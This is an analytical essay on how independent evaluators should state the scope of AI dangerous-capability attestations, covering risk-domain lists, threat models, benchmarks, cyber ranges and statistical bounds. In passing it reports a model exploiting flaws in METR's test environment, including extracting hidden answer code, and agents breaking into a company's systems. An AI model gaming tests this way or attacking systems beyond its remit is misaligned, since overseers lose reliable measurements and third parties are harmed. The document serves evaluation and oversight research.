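# Scope statements and scope limitations in AI capability attestations

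## What a capability attestation says and why its scope matters

An AI capability attestation is a signed statement by an evaluator, other than the company that built an AI model, that certain findings about the model are true. The findings at issue here concern danger: whether the model could help someone break into a power grid, say, or make a pathogen. The evaluator often keeps the tests private and releases only the conclusion. An invented attestation, about as short as one can be, might read:

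> The model reaches no critical capability threshold.

Suppose the evaluator who signed this statement tested the model only on forty text-only exercises in breaking into computer systems, and the model failed them all. The statement may be sincere, but a reader can't tell how much to conclude from it, because "no threshold" doesn't specify which thresholds the evaluator looked at.

A government official who reads only the sentence will probably assume it covers every danger people associate with such models, including biological weapons and loss of human control. The official would then believe the evaluator had vouched for the model's weakness in biology, even though the evaluator never asked it any questions about biology.

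A bank's head of security, who knows that the signatory does only cyber work, takes the sentence to mean that the model has no critical ability in cyberattack. This reading is much closer to the evidence but still claims too much, because forty exercises are only a sample of a large field. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* reports that performance can vary greatly between cyber domains, so a low score in one is not enough to judge how much the model might help in the others.

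An engineer who helped run the tests reads the sentence even more narrowly, to mean only that the model failed these forty exercises, in text, with this set-up. The evidence fully supports that reading, but the official can do very little with it.

An attestation's scope statement settles which of these readings the evaluator meant. The evaluator lists what they tested and what they did not: the risk domains (broad classes of harm, such as cyberattack), the threat models (specified routes to harm within a domain), the tasks, and the modalities (forms of input, output or action, such as text, images, speech or tool use). In the invented attestation, one more sentence would be enough to rule out the official's reading: "We tested cyber only, with forty text exercises, and did not test biology, chemistry, loss of control, images or speech."

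Evaluators can state some of the scope in the conclusion. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). It concluded that the model did not meet the Critical threshold for AI Self-Improvement in the second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities. That wording limits the conclusion to one domain, one level and one rulebook, so a reader would not mistake it for clearance in another domain, such as biology.

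### Evaluations and thresholds

A dangerous capability evaluation is a test, or more often a set of tests, of whether a model has skills that someone could use to cause serious harm. The AI Security Institute starts with a harm, such as an attack on critical infrastructure, and traces the steps back to a skill it can measure, such as a certain kind of coding. It then designs tests for those steps.

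Some tests are question sets that software grades against experts' marking schemes. Others give the model tools and a multi-step task, often a "capture the flag" exercise in which it must find data hidden in a target computer. Experts also probe models by hand. In the most laborious studies, evaluators compare people who have the model's help with people who have only other resources, such as internet search.

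Two difficulties limit what evaluators can conclude. The first is that directly testing whether a model can help cause a catastrophe would itself be dangerous, as the institute points out. Evaluators therefore use proxies and have to show, with specialists' help, that the proxies are good ones. The second is elicitation, which means drawing out what a model can really do. A model that declines to answer may look like one that cannot, so evaluators rewrite prompts, add tools, train the model further or get around its safeguards. Even so, the institute wrote that it had a long way to go before it could claim to elicit as much capability as a well-motivated attacker might.

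A threshold is a level of capability, fixed in advance, at which a developer or a law requires stronger protection. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, its members typically first assess whether a model crosses the threshold. If it does, they apply safeguards, test them, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. An attestation that a model falls short of a threshold supports skipping these later steps, so it matters whether the evaluator checked all the thresholds or only one.

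To conclude from "failed forty exercises" that a model is "below the threshold", evaluators also need a rule for which results would count as crossing it. The AI Security Institute described a long-term aim of having a set of evaluations for each threshold, with the decisive results defined beforehand. It wrote this before February 2025, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, and judged the science too immature for outside evaluations to certify that a system is safe. Models have since become much more capable, but this does not weaken the point about certification, because evaluators have more to rule out in a more capable model.

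### Developer, evaluator, reader

Every attestation involves a developer, an evaluator and a reader. The developer builds the model and controls access to it. The evaluator tests the model and signs the attestation. The reader is anyone who relies on the result but took no part in producing it, such as the users, policymakers, investors and insurers named in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026).

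Evaluators do different jobs under the same name. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes between confirming the developer's own tests, testing its claims by independent methods, and supplying expertise or staff that the developer lacks. A reader would want to know if an evaluator only confirmed the developer's tests, because that evaluator inherits the developer's choice of what to test, including any gaps. An evaluator that uses its own methods may still cover only a narrow area. OpenAI describes its independent lab work as open-ended testing in which outside teams use their own methods to reach a claim about "a particular frontier capability". For GPT-5, it coordinated outside assessments in areas including long-horizon autonomy, deception, the planning of laboratory work and offensive cybersecurity. It may be true that such a model was "independently tested" even though each attestation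 covers only part of what it can do.

The evaluator also depends on the developer, which a signature does not show. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published post. METR understood informally that the reviewers would check only for confidential material, and it reports that it changed no conclusions at their request. METR also says that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that drew on non-public information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Money is a smaller problem in this case, since METR states in *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* that it takes no payment for such work, though companies give it access and free use of their models.

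### Signing without publishing

An evaluator who wants to be believed would ordinarily publish the tests, but there are two good reasons to withhold tests of dangerous capabilities. First, the material can be hazardous. Brundage and colleagues note that in biosecurity, even the questions and answer keys may contain information that should not circulate widely. Second, once a developer has the questions, its next model may be trained on them, in which case the score would measure memorization.

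Exposure can also lower a score, which is the concern for an attestation of *low* capability. A developer that knew the forty cyber exercises could train its model to do badly on them while leaving the underlying skill intact. Brundage and colleagues want developers to promise not to view, keep or train on test material without the evaluator's consent. They also suggest that evaluators plant distinctive "canary" strings in the files to help show later whether a model had trained on them.

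This kind of secrecy is reasonable, but it makes the scope statement more important. A sceptic can open a public test set and see that it contains no chemistry, but has little more than the evaluator's description of a private one. Brundage and colleagues therefore want every audit report to have a scope section that lists the risk categories assessed, any exclusions and the reasons for them. Outsiders would get a summary of the scope, conclusions and level of assurance, and the auditor would attest that the summary is fair. It is harder to decide how much detail evaluators can give without exposing the tests, but naming a whole domain as untested reveals almost nothing about them.

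### Exclusions and scope limitations

The official who learns that nobody tested biology will want to know why, and the invented attestation is compatible with two quite different histories.

In one history, the evaluator and the developer agreed that the work would cover only cyber. Biology is then an exclusion, meaning an area left out of the agreed scope before testing began. In the other, they agreed on cyber and biology, and the evaluator prepared biology tests, but the developer never supplied the version of the model without safeguards that those tests needed. Biology is then a scope limitation, meaning evidence that the agreed scope required but the evaluator could not obtain. Biology goes untested in both histories, but an exclusion narrows the question, while a scope limitation leaves part of the agreed question unanswered. An evaluator who signs without disclosing a scope limitation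 is hiding that the agreed work was not completed.

Brundage and colleagues use "exclusion" for both planned omissions and refused access, and list denial of access among its possible reasons, alongside resource constraints and inapplicability. Separate terms are better because readers should not mistake a refusal for a planned omission. Financial auditors make a similar distinction, and their response to missing evidence depends on whether it is material (large enough to change readers' decisions) and pervasive (not confined to one part of the subject).

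METR's short post on GPT-5.6 Sol has something close to both a scope statement and a scope limitation. METR's testing focused on capabilities (what the model can do), not alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends). METR says it chose this focus because it considers capability the more important limit on catastrophic loss of control for current models, though it expects alignment to matter more as models improve. Because the post explains this choice, readers can judge whether they agree with it.

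The other gap was unintended. METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. The model exploited flaws in the test environment more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimated horizon was about 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40) if METR counted such attempts as failures, more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes, and 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) if it discarded them. METR considers none of these figures robust.

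METR's conclusion about the threshold rests on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, rather than on a successful measurement by METR as the signatory. That basis may well be sound, but someone who saw only the conclusion would not know about the difference. METR did not state in its post what the two sides had agreed to measure, so "scope limitation" fits the case only loosely. An outsider needs the agreed scope as well as the results to tell a limitation from an exclusion.

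### Outside evaluation by late 2026

Outside evaluation is an established activity, but it has no settled rules. METR's list of evaluation reports runs from GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023 to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. METR produced twelve of the fifteen entries in partnership with developers and three, all on Chinese models, with no company involvement. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the organisation more direct access to non-public information than earlier engagements had allowed. However, Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (November 2026) reports that much of the testing stays inside the companies that build the models.

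Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field as of December 2025 and found that assessments varied substantially in scope, access, rigour and transparency. Most evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user. Public reporting was sparse. Developers often left out the methods and sometimes did not name the evaluators. Neither developers nor evaluators typically published substantive threat models, and confidential, one-off contracts set the terms of the assessments. Readers often could not have worked out from this reporting which of the three readings applied. The Frontier Model Forum, writing for the developers, concedes that the lack of technical standards makes results hard to compare.

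Pressure for deeper access grew during 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July. In September, more than a hundred people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter asking developers to let independent evaluators work inside their companies, with full editorial control and openness about methods, access and terms. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced four such assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, their assignments concern alignment, monitoring and the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. None of the assignments is to determine whether a model crosses a biological or cyber threshold, so a reader who took the four assessors as a check on dangerous capabilities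 in general would repeat the official's mistake.

Critics focused on access. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained of "very narrow scopes." OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Without standards, evaluators negotiate for the right to describe the limits of their own work. OpenAI agreed that Apollo Research may publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work, an agreement that Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls an essential part of the pilot.

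## Declaring risk domains and threat models

Evaluators who win the right to describe the limits of their work still have to decide which limits to describe. The evaluator behind the invented attestation could list all forty cyber exercises accurately, and a reader who had never thought about biological weapons would still not notice that they weren't covered. Listing everything untested doesn't work either, because the list would be endless and would include many things no reader needs to know.

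An evaluator can avoid both problems by using a reference list, which is a list of risk domains set by someone else. The evaluator copies every item into the scope statement and marks it "tested" or "not tested". If biology had been on such a list, the evaluator in the example would have had to mark it "not tested" or visibly delete the line.

### Choosing a reference list

The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025. It is a voluntary set of commitments that developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The Commission's page, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), lists signatories including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which covers "systemic" risks, meaning effects that can spread at scale and damage public health, safety, fundamental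 rights or society as a whole.

Signatories must always assess four such risks, which form a "mandatory floor" in the terms of *Regulating AI Agents* (2026). Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, summarise them roughly as follows:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN):** enabling attacks or accidents of these kinds.
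- **Loss of control:** humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence:** enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical systems.
- **Harmful manipulation:** enabling someone to distort the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

Signatories must also look for further risks themselves. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) describes a structured process in which the developer compiles a list of risks after considering the nature of each and its sources, such as the model's capabilities and tendencies. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives the broad starting points as risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and societal well-being.

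Only the four fixed risks can serve as a reference list for finding gaps. The open-ended search may well reveal something important that the four leave out, but the developer records the results, so that list might have the same gaps an evaluator is checking for.

The other two candidates are California's SB 53, a law on catastrophic risks from frontier AI, and developers' own frameworks. Brundage and colleagues compared all three in January 2026, using four broad categories of their own. They grouped SB 53 with New York's RAISE Act, and combined the policies of companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon into another group.

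| Category | EU Code | SB 53 and RAISE | Company policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional misuse, such as cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, fraud and disinformation | Full | Partial | Partial |
| Unintended system behaviour, including loss of control | Full | Partial | Partial |
| Information security, such as theft of the model | Full | Full | Full |
| Emergent social phenomena, such as emotional dependence on AI | Partial | None | Partial |

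The Code does better, but by less than the table suggests. Brundage and colleagues count fraud and sexual abuse imagery as misuse, but neither is named in the Code's four fixed risks. The Code is presumably rated "full" because of its open-ended search. An evaluator who checks only the four fixed risks has therefore not covered the whole first row.

The label "Partial" also doesn't show which kinds of misuse a law or a company leaves out, and the grouped columns don't separate California from New York or one company from another. An evaluator who wants to use SB 53 should copy the statute's list of items into the scope statement, because most readers won't know what is on it from the law's name alone.

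The lists also group risks differently. Loss of control has its own heading in the Code, whereas Brundage and colleagues put it under unintended behaviour, next to accidents such as a system deleting critical files. An evaluator who tested only for such accidents could truthfully write "unintended behaviour: tested", and a reader used to the Code might take this to include loss of control. All three candidates include information security, but it mostly concerns how well a company guards its systems rather than what the model can do, so a capability attestation should mark it as outside its subject.

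Developers' frameworks are the weakest reference lists, since the company whose model is being tested decides what goes on them. They are still hard to avoid, because they contain many of the thresholds that attestations are about. METR's conclusion on GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, refers to one threshold in OpenAI's framework. The frameworks also change often, so a scope statement should give the version as well as the name. The five that the Future of Life Institute compared were all dated between April and September 2025.

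A sensible scope table would use the Code's four risks as rows and note in each row which of the developer's thresholds, if any, the evaluator checked. If a developer had dropped manipulation from its framework, the manipulation row would then have an obvious blank. The Code will also become outdated, and its drafting chairs recommended regular reviews, for instance every two years, in a statement included in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

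### The parts of a threat model

"Biology: tested" is better than silence, but it still covers far too much. Within a domain, an evaluator tests particular threat models, and a useful description of a threat model has five parts:

- the **actor**, who might be a lone novice, a criminal group, a state or the AI system itself;
- the **resources** that the actor has, such as money, equipment, training and time;
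- the **route**, or the steps from intention to harm;
- the **bottleneck**, the step at which such an actor would usually fail without the model;
- the **harm** at the end, including its rough scale.

An evaluator could find serious danger under one biology threat model and none under another, and the statement that biology was tested would be true after either test. For example, one threat model might involve a novice with laboratory access who tries to make a known virus and fails because of poor bench technique. Another might involve an experienced, state-funded team that already has the technique but needs help with a hard design problem. An AI model that explains basic procedures patiently could help the novice a great deal and the team hardly at all, while one that excels at scientific reasoning might help the team but not the novice.

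The bottleneck is the part of a threat model that evaluators are most likely to leave unstated, and it determines what a test needs to measure. If the novice struggles with technique, a written virology exam tests the wrong thing, however hard the questions are.

### What one laboratory trial covers

The largest public experiment on this question is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomized trial of 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant hands-on laboratory experience. Between June and August 2025, the participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet only.

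Participants attempted five tasks that together model "reverse genetics", the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The trial used a laboratory virus carrying a fluorescent marker. Nobody gave the participants a protocol or told them which materials to use. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

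Four people with language models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.759). The models seemed to help most with cell culture, where the success rate was 68.8% with models and 55.3% without (P = 0.059). The group with models also got further through the procedures, with a larger share of people than in the other group reaching each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps.

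The trial's results are too imprecise to support a claim of "no uplift in biology", meaning that the models gave no added ability to do harm. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, the estimated success rate on a typical task was 1.4 times as high with the models, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. These results are consistent with modest help or none, though a large effect on a typical task of this kind looks unlikely.

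Setting the trial against the parts of a threat model shows how far even this careful study reaches.

| Part | Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Novices working alone | Trained biologists, teams, states |
| Resources | An equipped laboratory, materials on site, eight weeks | Acquiring materials, setting up a laboratory |
| Route | Separate tasks from one workflow | A complete project, other biological routes, chemistry |
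| Bottleneck | Practical skill, choosing procedures and materials | Obstacles before or after the laboratory work |
| Harm | None; success meant meeting laboratory criteria | Whether completing the tasks would lead to casualties |

Participants could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, and could switch between them freely. The trial therefore measured access to a group of models and can't support an attestation about any single model. GPT-5, for instance, came out on 7 August, so participants had it for only about the last two weeks of the trial.

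Newer models could also change the result at the bottleneck. Participants struggled with the DNA assembly task partly because the models often gave them wrong sequences and materials. A more accurate model might remove that obstacle without improving participants' pipetting. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that some of what novices lacked was easier to learn by watching than by reading. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst case.

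An evaluator who ran the same trial on a single current model could describe its scope like this:

> In biology, we assessed one threat model, in which a novice working alone in an equipped laboratory, with materials on site, attempts separate steps towards making a virus from a known sequence. We did not assess trained biologists, the acquisition of materials, a complete project or any other biological threat.

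The entry is much less impressive than "biology: tested", but a health ministry could use it. Officials worried about misuse by a trained biologist would know they needed other evidence.

### What public benchmarks cover

Few evaluators can spend eight weeks in a laboratory, and much of the evidence about models comes from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) measured how well some of the best-known benchmarks cover the EU Code. They counted the questions that tested each of the thirteen capabilities and nine propensities (things a model tends to do) on a finer list from the Code.

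Their six benchmarks contained 194,955 questions, too many to sort by hand. Experts labelled a sample of 597, and the researchers chose the language model whose labels best matched the experts' to sort the rest. Hallucination, the tendency to state false things as fact, accounted for more than 100,000 questions. The counts for dangerous capabilities were tiny:

| Capability in the Code | Questions |
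|---|---|
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving | 642 |
| Offensive cyber | 31 |
| CBRN | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 0 |

A developer that reported excellent results on all six benchmarks would have shown almost nothing about whether its model could help with a weapon or escape control. However, Prandi and colleagues go too far when they suggest that developers are "flying blind", because the zeros cover only these six public tests, not everything that developers and evaluators do. The six benchmarks test general knowledge, reasoning, truthfulness and social bias. The selection leaves out coding tests, which bear on cyber offence and AI research, and SecureBio, a benchmark that the paper's own survey found in use at OpenAI and Anthropic.

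The smallest counts are also the least certain. The model's sorting of the questions matched the experts' well overall, but if only 17 of the 194,955 questions concern CBRN, the 597 sampled for the check probably included none of them. The check is therefore weak evidence of how many CBRN questions the model missed. Even if the model missed nine out of ten, the true count would be only about 170.

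The study also shows how easily a broad heading can inflate apparent coverage. The Code doesn't specify which capabilities belong to which of its four main risks, so Prandi and colleagues used their own judgement, and 88.2% of all the questions fell under harmful manipulation. Nearly all of these test hallucination or social bias. Only 642 questions, 0.3% of the total, test manipulation directly. An evaluator could cite either figure under "harmful manipulation", which is a good reason to name the capability tested as well as the domain.

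Nobody appears to have repeated the count in 2026. The closest later work is a dashboard by Emmerson and colleagues, who selected 19 public benchmarks to fit the Code's four risks and ran 1,188 items from them on 18 models. So all four risks now have public tests, though they describe the coverage as uneven and note that some harms may be missing.

Their scores don't answer the question a capability attestation asks, either. They combine a safety score *s*, based on how the model behaves when given harmful requests, with a general capability score *c*:

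score = *s*^(1−*w*) × (100 − *c*)^*w*

The user chooses the weight *w*. The score reflects only behaviour at *w* = 0 and only general capability at *w* = 1, with higher capability lowering the score. No value of *w* makes it measure whether a model could help make a biological weapon. A model might get a good CBRN score just by refusing to help. A scope statement that cited this score under "CBRN" would need to explain that it concerns behaviour.

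### Making omissions visible

Readers don't reliably notice gaps. Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 people to explore the dashboard and then rate their own understanding. Twenty were confident they knew what the scores meant, but only ten felt they understood what the scores did *not* represent. The sample was small and informal, and self-ratings are weak evidence. Still, these people could read a description of every benchmark with one click, which gave them more information than readers of a secret test's results have.

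*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that shows what is missing from benchmark documentation and reported results. It gathers published results and checks each benchmark's documentation against a fixed list of 28 fields, such as purpose, scoring method and known limitations. Readers see a completeness score and the number of missing fields. A separate check flags results that lack the settings needed to repeat the test. For non-specialists, the card describes such a gap in plain language, for example "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." The system gives no grades and sets no pass mark.

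Reuel and colleagues applied it to about 102,000 results from 635 benchmarks. In 96.5% of cases, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. The median benchmark had only 10.7% of its fields filled in. This second figure may understate how much documentation exists, because the system collects information automatically and had a matching source of detailed descriptions for only 211 of the benchmarks.

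The method suits scope statements well, but an attestation needs to start from the reference list rather than from a test result. An Evaluation Card starts from a test that someone ran and flags what they failed to report, so if nobody tested a model's biology skills, there is no card to show the gap. If each risk domain gets a row before anyone runs a test, biology still appears in the attestation, marked "not tested".

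### Threats that nobody has listed

A reference list exposes only the omissions that its writers thought of. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) identifies the completeness of evaluators' lists of harms as one of several hidden assumptions behind safety claims. When a model fails every task that evaluators derived from their list, they infer that it is probably safe, but this inference works only if the list was complete.

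Let *L* be the routes to harm that the evaluator listed, and *T* all the routes open to the model or its users. Perfect testing could show that the model fails on every route in *L*. To conclude that the model can't cause serious harm, the evaluator also needs *L* to include every route in *T*. The test results provide no evidence that it does, because each test comes from a route already in *L*.

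Barnett and Thiergart think the assumption might be justifiable for misuse by people. Evaluators would have to be rightly confident of finding every route that malicious actors could find. Domain experts can help with that, though a well-resourced state would be hard to anticipate. The assumption is much harder to defend for AI systems acting on their own, since they may notice routes that no human would, and adding more human experts doesn't obviously help.

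Under one proposal, developers would publish and justify their assumptions, and outside experts would review the justifications. If the justifications were inadequate, regulators could stop development even if the model had passed every test.

The natural objection is that nobody can show that a list of threats is complete, because a long search that finds nothing new may have been a poor search. If regulators required proof of completeness, they would have to stop every developer, whatever the test results.

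Barnett and Thiergart don't insist on proof, however. For high-risk systems, they want experts to judge that the assumptions hold "with very high probability", a demanding standard but a familiar kind of judgement. The objection therefore largely fails against their position on misuse. It is stronger against their position on autonomous systems. They concede that many of the assumptions can't currently be well justified, and if that remains true of autonomous systems, their rule would amount to a ban on advanced models that pose such risks. Some readers will think this refutes their position, while others will think a ban is the right policy. Who is right depends on how dangerous such systems are, which we can't determine from the logic of testing.

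An evaluator can accept Barnett and Thiergart's argument without taking a side on the ban. They also hold that nobody should draw conclusions about a model's capabilities beyond the specific tests without justified assumptions. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes a similar duty to limit reliance on a claim to what the evidence supports. Evaluators who write "The model is not dangerous" instead of "The model failed these tests, which represent these threat models" assume that the list of threat models is complete, and they should have to defend that assumption.

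The narrower wording leaves officials to decide what to do about threats nobody tested, and evaluators can help them by describing how they looked for threats. In a modest example, Brundage and colleagues checked their four categories against the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. The categories covered every incident except those that didn't involve frontier AI or didn't cause very significant harm.

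This is worth knowing, but it is weak evidence of completeness. A category as wide as "unintended system behaviour" will absorb almost any accident, including ones that no evaluator had thought to test for. Past incidents also can't include a harm that only more capable models could cause. At the level of threat models, where lists are much more likely to have holes, an evaluator might report the search itself:

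> We drew up our threat models with two virologists and a former intelligence analyst, starting from the EU Code's four risks. We considered eleven threat models, tested four, and stopped looking for more in March. We do not claim the list is complete.

Barnett and Thiergart accept that some details should stay private if publishing them would alert attackers to a new threat. Publishing the numbers and the experts' fields would rarely do that, and it would let readers ask, for example, why the evaluator never consulted a chemist.

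## Declaring tasks and modalities

A scope statement should describe the tasks the model had to do in the tests, as well as the threat models the evaluator chose. To test whether a model could attack a power grid, for example, evaluators give it a proxy task rather than access to a real grid. The proxy task stands in for one or more steps of the attack, and evaluators infer from the result what the model could do in a real one. The scope statement should describe the tasks in enough detail for an outsider to check that inference. It should also name the modalities, because a model that fails in plain text may succeed when given a command line.

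### From threat model to result

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, set out this reasoning link by link, and later work on proxy tasks builds on their method. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) dates its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The version by Goemans and colleagues argues from inability, meaning that the model couldn't do serious harm even with no safeguards. In outline, the cyber argument has these links:

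1. **Risk domain.** The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
2. **Type of attack.** Evaluators can list and test the known types. For new types that nobody can list in advance, the developer has to watch for attacks after release.
3. **Threat model.** The model can't raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting weaknesses in critical national infrastructure.
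4. **Proxy tasks.** Two sets of capture-the-flag exercises, one on finding weaknesses and one on exploiting them, have pass marks that match an apprentice's ability.
5. **Result.** The model scores below both pass marks, in a set-up that drew out its full ability.

Outsiders should look hardest at the move from infrastructure to exercises. The evaluator has replaced a claim about real attacks with a claim about a test, which is sound only if a model's failure on the test implies that the threat model is of no concern.

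For that to hold, the exercises must resemble the steps of the real attack or otherwise predict success at them. The pass marks must also match what real people can do. Evaluators can measure this by giving the same exercises to non-experts and apprentices who have only internet search, although volunteers in a study may lack a real attacker's motivation. Goemans and colleagues add that evaluators under commercial pressure might choose exercises the model happens to fail, so they want outsiders to check the selection.

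Scores on separate exercises also may not show how well a model combines skills. The AI security company Irregular reports in *CyScenarioBench* that models often do well on single tasks but fail when they have to sequence tasks or recover from their own errors. Passing isolated exercises can therefore overstate what a model could do in a whole operation. Failing one can also understate it, since a model may complete a real attack by a route that avoids the step it failed. A declaration should state whether the evaluator tested the steps singly or as a chain.

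In their 2024 template, Goemans and colleagues advise developers to test at least the "easiest" threat models, reasoning that a model that can't manage the basic scenarios is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere. This advice looks weaker now. It assumes that models and people find the same things easy, but the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) notes in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that models fail at some tasks people finish quickly, yet have no trouble with others that people find difficult. An evaluator who tested only basic scenarios should therefore list the advanced ones as untested.

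### A 32-step network attack

AISI built a task called The Last Ones, which is a cyber range, or simulated computer network that a model can attack. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) describes the task's 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours.

The attacker's aim is to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), this involves getting through several machines, stealing credentials and reverse-engineering software, with the steps grouped into nine milestones. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* describes a network of four subnets and about 20 machines.

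AISI also states that the range has no active defenders or defensive tools, and that a model is not penalized for actions that would set off alarms. The attacker starts with access to the network, so the range doesn't test how an attacker would get in.

In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones. It averaged 22 steps across all ten attempts, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI reported results for a newer version of Mythos Preview and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, including the first completions of a second range, Cooling Tower.

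| Range | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |

These counts support only a limited claim about real networks. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview can at least attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once given access, but said it could not be sure about well-defended ones. That conclusion seems suitably limited, and it would fit in one line of a scope statement.

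Ten attempts are also too few to estimate a success rate precisely. The exact 95% interval runs from about 7% to 65% for three successes in ten, and from 26% to 88% for six. The counts on The Last Ones don't show by themselves that the newer version was better, though its success on Cooling Tower also suggests it was. This imprecision hardly matters for a claim that the model *can* do something. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries five times has about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once.

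Failures are harder to interpret. Cooling Tower simulates a site with operational technology, the systems that run industrial equipment. The earlier version of Mythos Preview never completed it, but the model got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so AISI declined to conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial systems. A scope statement saying that the model was tested on industrial systems and failed would be wrong. The evaluator should report where the model stopped and list the later steps as not reached.

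By December 2026, AISI had tested models under some of the conditions missing from The Last Ones. Its newer range, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that it has no deliberately planted route in. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 runs that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. An inability argument in cyber for either Astra model would now need a very narrow threat model.

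The term "hardened network" still needs its own scope statement. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's caveats: the range had automated protection on its machines but no security team, one Windows defence was switched off, and the network was small and had no cloud services. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, think relevant assessments probably need active defenders who can detect and counter an attack, though such tests cost much more to build and depend on the defenders' skill.

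AISI also found that it had run a different task from the one it designed. An error in the range's router let the models reach protected services from their starting machine without first breaking into the outer ones. AISI disclosed the error. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that AISI plans to test a start outside the network and a start inside it separately. A declaration should describe the task the model actually faced, even if it differs from the plan.

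### What sixty failures rule out

Attestations of low capability mostly rest on failures, and an evaluator can calculate how much a run of failures rules out. Suppose the evaluator draws 60 tasks at random from a large pool, the model tries each one once, and it fails them all. If its true success rate on the pool is *p*, the chance of 60 failures in a row is

(1 − *p*)^60

The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%:

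*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

A model with a true success rate above 4.9% would fail all 60 tasks less than one time in twenty. Dividing 3 by the number of tasks approximates this bound, and here gives 5%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits the general result to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. For the forty exercises in the invented attestation, the exact bound is 7.2%.

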